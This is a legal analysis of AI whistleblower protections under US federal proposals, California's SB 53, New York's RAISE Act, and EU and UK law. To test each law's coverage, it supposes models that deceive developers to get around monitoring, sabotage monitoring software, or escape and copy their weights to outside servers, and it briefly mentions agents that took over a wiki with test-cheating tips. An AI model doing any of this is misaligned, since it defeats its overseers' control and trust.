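The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated defense bill on December 8. It said the text came from the bill the committee had approved on June 16 and the one the House had passed on July 22. It mentioned no version passed by the full Senate, which suggests that senators never voted on the amendments they had submitted. If so, the negotiators would have had to add the whistleblower language themselves. Both chambers would still have to pass the final bill, and the president would have to sign it.

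The Great American AI Act is a much larger proposal that combines whistleblower protections with reporting duties, compulsory outside audits and civil penalties, according to the law firm DLA Piper's summary, *US Federal*. Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released it as a discussion draft on June 4, 2026, to gather comments before introducing a bill (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). Sayidali and colleagues welcomed its whistleblower clauses only "to an extent" and still rated S. 1792 the strongest proposal, mainly because it protects reports of dangers that break no law.

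The draft ran into opposition from industry, labor and civil society groups, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* noted that many observers thought it unlikely to get through committee or the House. In July its sponsors took a narrower approach with the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone bill drawn from the draft, with audits and transparency reports for frontier developers.

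The proposals differ most in their effect on state law. S. 1792 has no clause overriding it, so a New York employee could still use section 740 and a California employee could still use SB 53. An amendment with nearly the same text would presumably leave state law alone too. The Great American AI Act would override certain state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It is unlikely to override section 740, which is a general employment law, but more likely to override SB 53, which regulates AI developers directly.

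An employee could lose protection even if Congress left state whistleblower rules untouched. The FRONTIER Act would set national standards for transparency, audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). If those standards replaced California's requirements, employees would have fewer violations to report under state law. That would leave them worse off unless Congress also passed a strong federal whistleblower law.

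### Gaps in the bill

Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) argue in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that S. 1792 already does most of what a good AI whistleblower law should. But they say it could leave some people unprotected, including outside evaluators whom a developer hires to test its models.

Under the bill's definitions, an independent tester whom the developer pays directly is a contractor and has protection. But many evaluators work for a separate organization. If one of them told Congress about an alarming result, the developer could cancel its contract with the organization, and the evaluator might have no claim because the developer was never their employer. The organization has no claim either, since the bill protects only individuals. Evaluators see some of the same results as the developer's own staff, and they may depend on the developer's goodwill for their next contract.

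Gitau and colleagues also criticize the bill for covering violations of federal law but not of state AI laws. An employee who told a member of Congress that a developer had ignored its published safety framework, in breach of SB 53, would have to show something more, such as that the breach also created a substantial and specific danger. But a company can ignore its own framework without creating such a danger. This omission will matter a great deal as long as states write most of the rules for AI developers.

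The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) recommends that the law require employers to tell workers about their rights and set requirements for the agencies that receive reports. The bill does neither. Without a notice, an employee may never learn that the bill overrides a frightening contract, or that the 90 days have begun. The bill also doesn't require any agency to investigate the danger. The Labor Department would decide whether the company had punished the tester, and the model could stay in use the whole time.

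### The case against broad protection

AI whistleblower bills have few open opponents. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* observes that they have been less controversial than one might expect, even among industry figures who usually resist regulation. Some prominent critics of SB 1047, the broader California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, approved of SB 53. Still, protecting reports of dangers that break no law has drawbacks.

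One is that the law could protect weak or self-serving claims. Experts disagree so widely about AI that an employee could find a respectable source for almost any fear. Someone who expects to lose their job for poor work could send an agency a vague warning and then call the dismissal retaliation. The reasonable-belief test and the *Chambers* factors should defeat many such claims, and a protected report does not prevent a company from firing someone for an unrelated reason. But it can be difficult to establish why someone was fired. Sayidali and colleagues report that OpenAI fired a safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. A broad law would send more disputes like this to a hearing, including some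 in which the company had done nothing wrong, and both sides would bear costs.

Leaks are a more serious worry for security reports than for most others. A report that explains how a thief could steal a model also serves as instructions for stealing it, and the bill would protect an employee who sent one to any member of Congress. Like the trade-secret immunity, the bill sets no rules for how the recipient should store the report. It does limit the risk by leaving the press out of its protected recipients and protecting only "lawful" acts. Congress could reduce the risk further, without narrowing what employees may say, by naming an office equipped to receive such reports.

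The cost to ordinary businesses is harder to dismiss, because the bill defines AI and employers so broadly that a small company that trains a model to predict its sales could face a federal complaint and double back pay. Supporters can reply that whistleblowers often save the public money. Princeton CITP credits their tips with nearly $53 billion, or about 70%, of the civil fraud money that the United States recovered between 1987 and 2023. That figure is evidence of how much insiders know, but it is weak evidence about this bill, because fraud cases return money to the government and many of those whistleblowers could expect a share. A warning that prevents an AI accident produces no such payment, and nobody can easily measure the damage it avoided. Congress could meet much of the objection about cost by limiting the danger provision to developers of advanced models, but the provision would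 then not cover the hospital with the faulty dosing model.

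## California's SB 53: who may report what, and to whom

SB 53 added sections 1107 and 1107.1 to California's Labor Code. They protect some employees who report a catastrophic danger, even if no law has been broken, but only at frontier developers, which train advanced models. The older section 1102.5 protects employees in any industry who report lawbreaking. What an AI employee can report with legal protection therefore depends partly on their job and partly on how much computing power their employer has used to train a model.

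### Reports of lawbreaking and reports of danger

Under section 1102.5, any employee may report what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal rule. This protection became much more useful to AI employees when SB 53 gave developers new legal duties. As LawAI explains, an employee can now report that a large developer ignored its own safety framework, misled the public about catastrophic risk, or failed to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days. Employees in any job may report these violations, but only a *covered employee*, whose job deals with the risk of such incidents, may report a danger that breaks no law.

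| | A violation of law, including SB 53 | A catastrophic danger that breaks no law |
|---|---|---|
| Who may report it | Any employee | Covered employees of frontier developers |
| Recipients outside the company | Any government or law enforcement agency, or a public body holding an inquiry | The Attorney General or a federal authority |
| Recipients inside the company | A person with authority over the employee, or an employee who can investigate, discover or correct the violation | A person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate, discover or correct the problem |

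Employees could miss this protection by reporting a danger to someone who isn't on the shorter list of recipients. A tester who warned the Office of Emergency Services could not rely on it, although that office receives the companies' own incident reports. A warning to a product manager who could delay the launch might not qualify either, unless the manager supervised the tester or was also a covered employee.

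Luskin (2025) objects in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* that SB 53 does not specify whether "Attorney General" means California's or the United States'. It almost certainly means California's, because the act requires the Attorney General to report to the state legislature each year on what covered employees have disclosed. Luskin and LawAI both doubt whether a member of Congress counts as a "federal authority", and the text does not settle that.

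Section 1102.5 is broader than SB 53 in some respects. It applies even if reporting problems is part of the employee's job, as it usually is for a safety tester, and it forbids retaliation against someone the company only suspects of planning to report. It also protects relatives, whom SB 53 leaves out. LawAI criticizes this omission because spouses in the Bay Area often both work in AI, but the omission affects only the relatives of people who report dangers that break no law.

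The older section, 1102.5, also has a serious weakness for AI employees. According to FindLaw, it does not apply when an employer acts against someone for breaching trade secret confidentiality. A company could argue that an unpublished test report was a trade secret and that it fired the engineer for handing over the document, whatever the document showed. Section 1107.1 has no such exception, so a covered employee who reports a breach of SB 53 is probably safer than a colleague who makes the same report under section 1102.5 alone.

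What most employees can report depends heavily on what their company has promised in its framework. If the company has committed to testing every frontier model before release for whether it could help someone make biological weapons, an engineer outside the safety team could report a skipped test as a violation without having to predict any deaths. Employees have less to report if the framework is vague. Frontier developers with yearly revenue of $500 million or less don't have to publish a framework.

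Reporting a missed deadline is also difficult. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company has not reported the incident, but incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so the employee can't check public records for one. LawAI points out that this gives companies a reason to tell their staff when they have filed a report.

### Employees, contractors and evaluators

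A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", according to FindLaw. Most of these incidents involve actual harm: theft of or tampering with a model's weights that causes injury or property loss, loss of control that causes injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk. A critical safety incident also occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test meant to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

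LawAI thinks a court could read "responsible" broadly enough to include anyone who works on information security, or narrowly enough to include only safety team members who deal with catastrophic risks. Either reading could leave out engineers who train models, though they are often the first to see a model behave strangely. The company also writes the job descriptions, so it has some influence over who appears to be responsible for what.

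Under these definitions, SB 53 protects covered employees who report a catastrophic risk before anyone is hurt. The list of critical safety incidents determines whose job qualifies, but it does not limit what that person may report, and a catastrophic risk is by definition something that has not happened yet. The San Francisco Public Press misunderstood this in a December 2025 investigation, which reported that the law mostly protects employees only after someone has been hurt. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, told the newspaper that he thought protection applied "before or after" harm occurs.

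SB 53 does not mention contractors, though LawAI notes that frontier companies often use them for safety tests and management. A contractor who works full-time for one company over a long period could argue in court that they are an employee. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) notes that the state defines "employee" and joint employer broadly, and suggests that developers ensure their contractors also comply with the law. Section 1102.5 also applies to some companies that get workers through a labor contractor, so an agency worker may have a claim against the AI company if it punishes them for reporting lawbreaking.

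Outside evaluators have less protection, as they would under the federal bill. An employee of a nonprofit that tests models could use section 1102.5 against the nonprofit if it fired them for telling the state that a developer had broken the law. But SB 53 does not bar the developer from cutting off the nonprofit's access to its models.

### Which risks are catastrophic

Under SB 53, a *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing at least one of the following:

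- giving expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

LawAI objects that a risk of 49 deaths would not count as catastrophic under the law. An engineer who was certain that an escaped model would kill exactly 49 people and seriously injure nobody could not report it as a catastrophic risk. If the model would also seriously injure two people, the engineer could, because the law counts the dead and the seriously injured together.

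SB 53's numerical thresholds refer to how bad an incident could be, not to its expected toll. If an engineer estimated a 10% chance of 490 deaths, the expected toll would be 49, but the possible incident would be far above the threshold. Probability matters only through words such as "foreseeable" and "material", which the law does not define. The employee must also have reasonable cause to believe there is a "specific and substantial danger", and a judge could draw on federal cases with similar wording to reject a warning as too speculative.

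LawAI is also concerned that hundreds of deaths would not count if they happened in separate incidents. For example, an escaped model might attack a different hospital each month and kill 20 patients each time, causing 240 deaths in a year but never more than 50 in one attack. If it attacked all twelve hospitals on the same night, a court would probably see one incident. An employee could argue that the monthly attacks were also one incident because they all resulted from the same escape. That argument might work, since the law does not define "incident", but few people would want to risk their career on it.

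A cyberattack that a human directs is generally not covered, however many people it might kill, because the law requires that the model act without meaningful human oversight. Oddly, a model's help to a human does count when the harm involves weapons. A tester could report that a model might help a terrorist spread a virus, but perhaps not that it might help the same terrorist open a dam by hacking its controls. The answer is less clear if the terrorist gave the model one broad order and let it choose the targets and methods, because the tester could argue that nobody was meaningfully overseeing the attack.

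A model that evades its developer's control meets part of the definition, but there must also be a foreseeable risk of mass harm. The OpenAI agents that took over a German wiki arguably evaded the company's control, but tips on cheating in tests would not themselves cause mass harm. An employee would have had to argue that the episode showed the agents could escape again and do something far worse. The employee would not have to wait for the company to release the model, because the definition includes risks from developing, storing or using it.

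The billion-dollar figure may not help employees who report a purely financial danger. Section 1107.1 protects reports of a danger "to the public health or safety" that results from a catastrophic risk. A model that could steal $2 billion from banks without human help would pose a catastrophic risk under the definition, but a company could argue that it did not endanger public health or safety.

SB 53 also excludes risks posed by information that people can easily find elsewhere and by the federal government's lawful activity. Legislators added the government exclusion on September 5, 2025, about two months after the Defense Department announced partnerships with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to the Public Press. This part of the law would not protect an employee who warned that a lawful military use of a model could kill thousands of people.

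### Notices and anonymous reports

Frontier developers must tell covered employees about their rights. A company can post a permanent notice in the workplace, with equivalent notices for new and remote staff, or it can send every covered employee a written notice each year and make sure they acknowledge it. Unlike a posted notice, the yearly notice requires the company to decide who is covered, so an acknowledged copy would be useful evidence if the company later disputed that an employee was covered.

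Large frontier developers must also provide a "reasonable" internal process for anonymous reports from covered employees. The company must update the employee who made the report each month on its investigation and any action it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, though it need not share them with an officer or director whom the employee has accused of wrongdoing. These quarterly reports create a record of what directors knew and when, which could be important evidence if someone later accused the company of concealment.

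Employees can go to the attorney general without using this process first, and some may not trust it. LawAI notes that SB 53 does not expressly forbid a company from trying to find out who sent a report. If only a small safety team can use the process, the sender may be easy to identify. The law also doesn't define what makes the process "reasonable", so a company might assign the reports to its own lawyers, whose duty is to the company.

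LawAI also found that SB 53 sets a lower standard for filing an anonymous report than for protection from retaliation. An employee may file if they believe in good faith that their information indicates a catastrophic danger or a breach of SB 53. Protection requires "reasonable cause to believe", which demands some objective basis as well as sincerity. For example, an employee might hear from a colleague that a model has been sabotaging its monitoring software, believe it, and file a report without having seen any logs. That would be a proper use of the process, but if the company identified and fired them, a court could decide that a secondhand remark was not reasonable cause.

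Legislators could fix this by protecting anyone who uses the internal process in good faith. That would protect some poorly supported reports, but the harm should be small because the information never leaves the company.

### Injunctions, fees and penalties

An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, and if they win, the court may order the company to pay their legal fees. Once the employee has shown that their report contributed to a dismissal, SB 53 makes the dismissal fairly hard for the company to defend.

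The most valuable remedy may be an early injunction. Under section 1107.1 (reproduced by FindLaw), a court must grant appropriate temporary relief if there is reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law. The court must also consider whether the company's conduct would discourage other covered employees from using their rights. A judge could presumably order the company to reinstate a dismissed tester while the case continued. An appeal would not suspend the order, but the company could still discipline the tester for unrelated misconduct.

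Luskin complains that SB 53 does not specify back pay, reinstatement, or compensatory and punitive damages, so an employee might have to fight for them in court. SB 53 also permits compulsory arbitration, which the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would not. But it leaves other remedies in place, and Luskin notes that California employees can already sue for wrongful discharge if their dismissal violates public policy. Some employees may find that claim more useful than the new law because it does not depend on SB 53's narrow definitions.

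The penalties are badly out of proportion. Under section 1102.5, an employer owes an employee up to $10,000 for each act of retaliation, which is about ten minutes' revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year. Under SB 53, as reproduced by AGORA, a large frontier developer can owe up to $1 million for failing to publish a required document, failing to report an incident or ignoring its own framework. A company that never published its framework and then fired the engineer who reported this could face a penalty a hundred times larger for the missing document than for the firing.

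Even the $10,000 penalty may not be available to someone who reports a danger that breaks no law, because it applies to violations of section 1102.5, which covers only reports of lawbreaking. LawAI expects any real deterrent to come from employees' own lawsuits. Only the attorney general can seek the $1 million penalties, and only from large developers.

### Coverage depends on training compute

SB 53's special protections apply only if the employer is a frontier developer. The threshold for that status is 10^26 computing operations, counting a model's original training and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Companies do not have to publish how many operations they have used. On January 26, 2026, LawAI counted only two publicly known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI was known to qualify as a large frontier developer. The list did not include Anthropic or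 Google DeepMind, although both build some of the world's most capable models.

A December 2026 statement by Anthropic showed how little outsiders can infer about training compute from a model's abilities. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 operations. Public estimates had typically been too high. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, quoted Kaplan's remark that many models had used "considerably less" and noted a later clarification that the figures included reinforcement learning.

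Anthropic may still be covered. One model above the threshold makes a company a frontier developer, even if the company never releases it, and "most" allows for several such models. Someone replying to backslashN guessed that Anthropic's largest models had exceeded the threshold. A company that publishes a framework to comply with SB 53 would also find it awkward to tell a court that the law did not apply to it.

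At a covered company, a model's size affects what employees can report. The Labor Code sections refer to "foundation models", a category with no minimum amount of compute, so a covered employee may report a catastrophic danger from a smaller model. But the company's duties to publish test results and report incidents apply only to models above the compute threshold. If Anthropic is a frontier developer and a smaller Claude model posed such a danger, a safety tester could report it, but an engineer in another department might have no violation to report because those duties would not apply to the model.

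An employee who is wrong about whether their company meets the threshold could lose protection. Section 1102.5 protects employees who reasonably but mistakenly believe the company broke the law, so it would probably protect someone who reported a missing framework at a company that turned out to be exempt. But section 1107.1 binds only frontier developers. A tester who correctly reported a danger that broke no law could therefore be unprotected because the company's largest training run had used only 9 × 10^25 operations.

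California may change the threshold. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026), lists which companies to cover among the choices the state still faces in implementing SB 53. By January 2027 the Department of Technology must recommend any updates to the definitions, taking into account whether outsiders can verify who is covered. AB 1, a bill introduced on December 7, would lower the threshold to 10^25 operations, according to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026). That would probably cover more developers, but their employees' protection would still depend on a number of operations that the company knows best.

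### How the bill became narrower

Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025) describes SB 53 as mainly a whistleblower bill when the California Senate passed it on May 28, 2025. Early drafts protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer. Amendments made between September 2 and 5, shortly before final passage, limited the special protections to covered employees, according to the Public Press. The final version also cut the maximum fine for catastrophic incidents from $10 million to $1 million and dropped independent audits.

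Nobody has said publicly who asked for the narrower definition. Wiener told the newspaper he could not recall the details, and his office would not name the people involved. The office acknowledged talks with TechNet, a trade group representing AI companies, and "technical assistance" from Anthropic, which later supported the bill. Neither fact proves that a company wrote the whistleblower amendments.

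Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, defended the compromise. He said AI companies had worried about insiders revealing proprietary information, and that if the law protected too many people, more people might use it unfairly. The argument has some force for reports to the press, but less for SB 53, which protects only reports to officials and colleagues and requires a reasonable basis for them.

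The Signals Network, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers, and the advocacy group Oakland Privacy both backed early drafts but were disappointed by the final version. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy said employees would need "a crystal ball" to show that a risk would cause enough damage. That exaggerates the difficulty, because they need only reasonable cause to believe it would. But an employee deciding whether to speak cannot know how a judge will apply that standard to a technology with almost no accident record.

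Wiener called protecting people who report dangers that may not involve breaking the law a "very bold new step." The Public Press found that federal laws for the aviation, car and rail industries already protected such people, including contractors. Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, which was vetoed, would also have protected contractors and advisers.

### What is known about its use

No official figures on covered employees' reports exist yet. Starting January 1, 2027, the attorney general must publish an anonymized summary of them each year. The reports are exempt from public records requests, so employees may have sent dozens without the public knowing. As of early December 2026, no court appeared to have published a decision under section 1107.1.

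OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, which ABC News reported in October, could have been an early test of SB 53. Their work may well have made them covered employees, but they would still have to show that they told a permitted recipient about a catastrophic danger or a violation. A general complaint that the company put its own interests ahead of safety would probably not be specific enough.

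### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the California and Illinois laws, which all cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. To protect whistleblowers, however, New York relies on section 740 of its existing labor law instead of special rules for AI companies. Section 740 protects reports of any violation of law, so the RAISE Act still helps whistleblowers indirectly by adding legal requirements for developers.

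Section 740 is broader than SB 53 in the most important ways. It protects contractors and staff in any role, regardless of how much compute the company used, and does not require the reported danger to threaten a minimum number of deaths. An engineer in New York could therefore tell a public body that a model was giving hospital patients the wrong doses, while a safety tester in California would need to find a violation of law.

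California's law has some advantages for the employees it covers. They may go straight to the attorney general, while New York employees must usually try in good faith to notify their employer first. New York also has no equivalent of California's process for anonymous reports, with its monthly updates and quarterly reports to directors. A safety tester with strong evidence that an escaped model could kill thousands of people might prefer California's rules, but almost anyone else at an AI company would be better off with New York's.

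## The European Union and the United Kingdom

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have staff in Europe. Whistleblower protection there does not depend on whether a person works in safety or how much computing power their employer has used. The European Union protects a wide range of people, but mainly when they report a breach of EU law. Fewer kinds of people are protected in the United Kingdom, but the law there covers reports of a danger to someone's health or safety even if nobody has broken a law.

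### The Whistleblower Directive

The main European rules are in the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), known as the Whistleblower Directive. A directive sets out what member states' own laws must achieve, so an employee in Paris relies on French law, which may give more protection than the directive requires. Koivula and Koch write in a guide for AI whistleblowers that all member states had passed such laws by July 2025, but that the European Commission had found several of them too weak, both in the breaches they covered and in their protection against retaliation.

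The Directive covers almost anyone who learns of a breach through work, including employees, self-employed contractors, shareholders, directors, trainees, volunteers and suppliers' staff. It covers former workers too, and job applicants who learn of a breach during recruitment. It also protects the whistleblower's colleagues and relatives, and people who help with a report.

The Directive protects outside evaluators much better than SB 53 or the American federal bill does. Suppose a nonprofit in Berlin tests a developer's model, one of its testers reports a breach, and the developer cancels the nonprofit's contract. The Directive counts early cancellation of a contract as retaliation, and it protects organizations that the whistleblower owns or works for. A group that only advised the tester would have a weaker claim because, as Koivula and Koch note, only individuals can qualify as helpers.

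Whistleblowers need reasonable grounds to believe, when they report, that their information is true and falls within the Directive's scope. A reasonable suspicion is enough. They may report breaches that have not happened yet but are very likely to, attempts to conceal a breach, and conduct that complies with the wording of a rule but defeats its purpose. People who knowingly report false information face penalties.

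Companies with 50 or more workers must have an internal reporting channel. They must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within a further three months. Employees can instead go straight to a national authority, whereas New York's law usually requires them to report internally first. The authority must also acknowledge the report within seven days and give feedback within three months, or six in justified cases.

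The Directive also protects some people who go to the press or post information online, which none of the American laws for private employees discussed so far does. An engineer may go public after reporting to an authority if nobody has taken appropriate action by the deadline. The engineer may also go public immediately with reasonable grounds to believe one of the following:

- the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, for example because it could cause irreversible damage
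- reporting to an authority would risk retaliation
- the authority is unlikely to deal with the breach effectively, for example because someone may destroy the evidence

A model that had copied itself to servers outside its developer's control might meet the first condition. Relying on that condition would still be risky, because a judge might disagree that there was an emergency, and Koivula and Koch warn that member states have written this part of their laws differently.

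If the company dismisses the engineer, the engineer has to prove only that they made a report and suffered harm. The court must then presume that the company was retaliating unless the company proves that it had good reasons, such as poor work.

A contract cannot take these rights away, even through a clause that sends future disputes to arbitration. The engineer is also not liable for disclosing a trade secret if they reasonably believed this was necessary to reveal the breach. The Directive does not override rules on classified information or lawyers' confidentiality, and it offers no immunity to someone who committed a separate crime, such as hacking, to get the evidence.

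### How the AI Act came under the Directive

The Directive protects reports about listed areas of EU law, such as product safety, public health and data protection. The EU adopted it five years before the AI Act, so it did not mention AI. Article 87 of the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*, applies the Directive to people who report infringements of the Act.

Article 87 took effect on August 2, 2026. Before then, the Commission held that protection did not automatically apply to reports about the AI Act, according to *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026). But the AI Whistleblower Initiative argued in *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) that the Directive already covered the Act because the Act was a product safety law. That argument could still matter to someone fired for a report made in the spring of 2026.

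The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act just before Article 87 took effect. It entered into force on July 27, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The amendment left Article 87 and its starting date unchanged but postponed most duties on high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 or August 2028. Until then, employees who work on those systems will have fewer breaches to report.

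The delay doesn't affect the duties on general-purpose models, which include the large models behind chatbots. Those duties have applied since August 2025, and the EU's AI Office has been able to enforce them since August 2026, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

### When a hidden danger is a breach

Because the Directive protects reports of breaches, an employee who sees a danger must connect it to a legal duty. A general warning that the industry is moving too fast would not qualify. For the most advanced models, the relevant duties are mainly in Article 55 of the AI Act, which requires providers of general-purpose models with *systemic risk* to evaluate those models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. Systemic risk means, roughly, a large-scale risk to health, safety, fundamental rights or society from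 a model's advanced capabilities, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*.

The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. A Claude model just below California's threshold would therefore be well above the European one.

A company can breach these duties by ignoring a risk, whatever it tells the public. If internal tests showed that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and the company left the result out of its risk assessment, an employee could report that as a breach of Article 55. If the company instead assessed the risk, reduced it and told the AI Office everything, keeping the result from the public would probably not be a breach.

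An unreported incident is harder to classify because the Act defines a serious incident by the harm it causes. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024), the model must directly or indirectly lead to at least one of these:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
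- serious harm to property or the environment

The Act requires companies to report such incidents "without undue delay". Companies can voluntarily sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) to help show that they comply with the Act. The code gives them two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Its examples of cybersecurity breaches include a model copying its own weights out of the company. An employee could therefore reasonably think that the company had to report this, even if nobody was hurt.

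The code also makes it harder to hide near misses. Signatories give the AI Office a report on each model, with all relevant test results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. They must update the report if new information, such as a near miss, materially undermines their case that the risks are acceptable. But according to the Future of Life Institute, breaking the code does not automatically breach the Act, and following it does not conclusively prove compliance. An employee should therefore connect a missed deadline to the Act's own rule against undue delay.

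One passage in the code is broader than the Directive. It describes a healthy company as one that does not retaliate against people who give authorities information about systemic risks, even if the information does not concern a breach. But the passage is only an example of good practice, so an employee probably couldn't sue over it.

The biggest uncertainty concerns models that a company has built but not released. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, according to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*. But the introductory text in the European Commission's *Recital 115* refers to serious incidents caused by a model's "development or use". Koivula and Koch think it is unclear whether the Directive covers risks that arise only from a company's internal use of a model. This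 gap is serious because outsiders know least about unreleased models.

### Reporting to the AI Office

In November 2025, the AI Office opened a reporting channel for people with a professional connection to AI providers. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* accepts reports and supporting documents in any official EU language. The sender can stay anonymous and use a secure inbox to follow the report's progress and answer questions. According to AIWI, three designated staff members receive the reports and need the sender's consent to share identifying information with third parties. A document can still identify its sender if only a few people at the company had access to it.

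According to Pingen, the AI Office confirms receipt of a report within seven working days, says within 14 whether it can handle the case, and gives feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases. The European Commission's separate *AI Act Complaints Tool* is open to the public but requires a name and contact details, so an employee who used it by mistake could lose their anonymity.

The AI Office invites some reports that the Directive does not protect. According to AIWI, the Office welcomes information about any activity that could endanger fundamental rights, health or public trust. An employee could respond by reporting a danger that breaks no EU law, and would then have no protection under the Directive if the company found out.

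The Directive gives people who report a breach to an EU body the same protection as people who report to a national authority. It is less clear whether they may go to the press if the EU body does nothing, because the Directive defines the waiting time by the deadlines for national authorities. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of the code asked for a channel with equal rights, including options for public disclosure. The AI Office has adopted similar deadlines, but it cannot change the Directive. Someone who may want to go public later would be safer also reporting to a national authority.

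### The United Kingdom

The UK protects whistleblowers under the Employment Rights Act 1996. A worker must reasonably believe that a disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show one of several kinds of wrongdoing or danger. One is that the health or safety of any individual "has been, is being or is likely to be endangered", even if the danger breaks no law and threatens only one person. Another is the deliberate concealment of information about any of the other kinds.

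The word "likely" may make it harder to protect warnings about rare disasters. In Kraus v Penna (2003), an appeal tribunal interpreted the word, in another part of the same list, as "more probable than not". A researcher who sees a 1% chance that a model will kill thousands of people might seem to fail that test. The researcher could reply that the test is whether people are likely to be endangered, not killed, and that a 1% chance of death is already a danger.

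The Act covers employees, agency workers and many contractors, but generally not the truly self-employed or outside job applicants. It makes any agreement void to the extent that it would prevent a protected disclosure. A confidentiality clause could still stop an engineer from selling training methods to a rival, but not from making a protected report about a dangerous test.

The conditions become stricter the further outside the company a worker takes the information. A worker who tells their employer needs only the reasonable beliefs described above. They may also tell a lawyer while getting legal advice. To tell a *prescribed person*, an official or body the government has listed to receive certain kinds of reports, a worker must also reasonably believe that the information is substantially true and within that person's remit. A worker who goes to a newspaper must also act reasonably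 and not for personal gain. Usually they must have told the employer or a prescribed person first, or have had good reason to fear retaliation or the destruction of evidence. The law relaxes this last requirement for exceptionally serious problems.

No body appears to be prescribed specifically for AI risks. The Health and Safety Executive is listed for dangers to the public from people's work, which could include an AI test, though its inspectors usually deal with factories and building sites. The Information Commissioner covers data protection. Members of Parliament can receive reports on any listed subject, so an MP may be a practical choice. The government's AI Security Institute has the experts to understand a report about an escaped model, but it does not appear on the list, so a worker who went there would probably have to meet the stricter conditions that apply to reports to newspapers.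 Koivula and Koch found a similar gap in Ireland, which had not yet prescribed anyone for AI.

### One escape, three offices

Suppose a large frontier developer based in San Francisco is testing a model that it already sells worldwide. The model escapes from the test and copies its weights to a rented server. Staff delete the copy two days later, nobody is hurt, and executives decide not to tell any authority. Three engineers, employed locally in San Francisco, Paris and London, have seen the logs.

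| | San Francisco | Paris | London |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may report | A covered employee, or any employee who reasonably suspects a violation of law | Anyone who learned of the escape through work | Employees, agency workers and many contractors |
| What they must reasonably believe | That the escape reveals a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation | That the company breached EU law or, under French law, that there is a threat to the general interest | That someone's health or safety is endangered or likely to be, or that the company broke a legal duty |
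| Main outside recipients | State attorney general or a federal authority | A French authority or the AI Office | A prescribed person, such as an MP |
| Going to the press | Not protected | Protected after official inaction, or in an emergency | Protected if reasonable and under strict conditions |

The San Francisco engineer has the hardest case to make. SB 53 may not have required the company to report the escape, because nobody was hurt. If it did not, an engineer outside the safety team would need another violation to report, and a covered employee would have to explain how the escape showed a catastrophic risk.

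The Paris engineer can argue that the company failed to report a serious incident or to secure its model. The Directive applies even though the escape happened at the American parent company, because it covers other organizations that the engineer deals with through work. French law, strengthened in 2022, also protects good-faith reports of a threat or harm to the general interest, even without a breach. An engineer in a country that had done only what the Directive requires would not have that alternative.

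The London engineer can make either a safety argument or a legal one. The safety argument depends on what the stolen model could do, because a copy on a server does not endanger anyone by itself. The legal argument may rely on a breach of foreign law, including the AI Act. The executives' deliberate silence could also count as concealment if it hid a danger or a breach.

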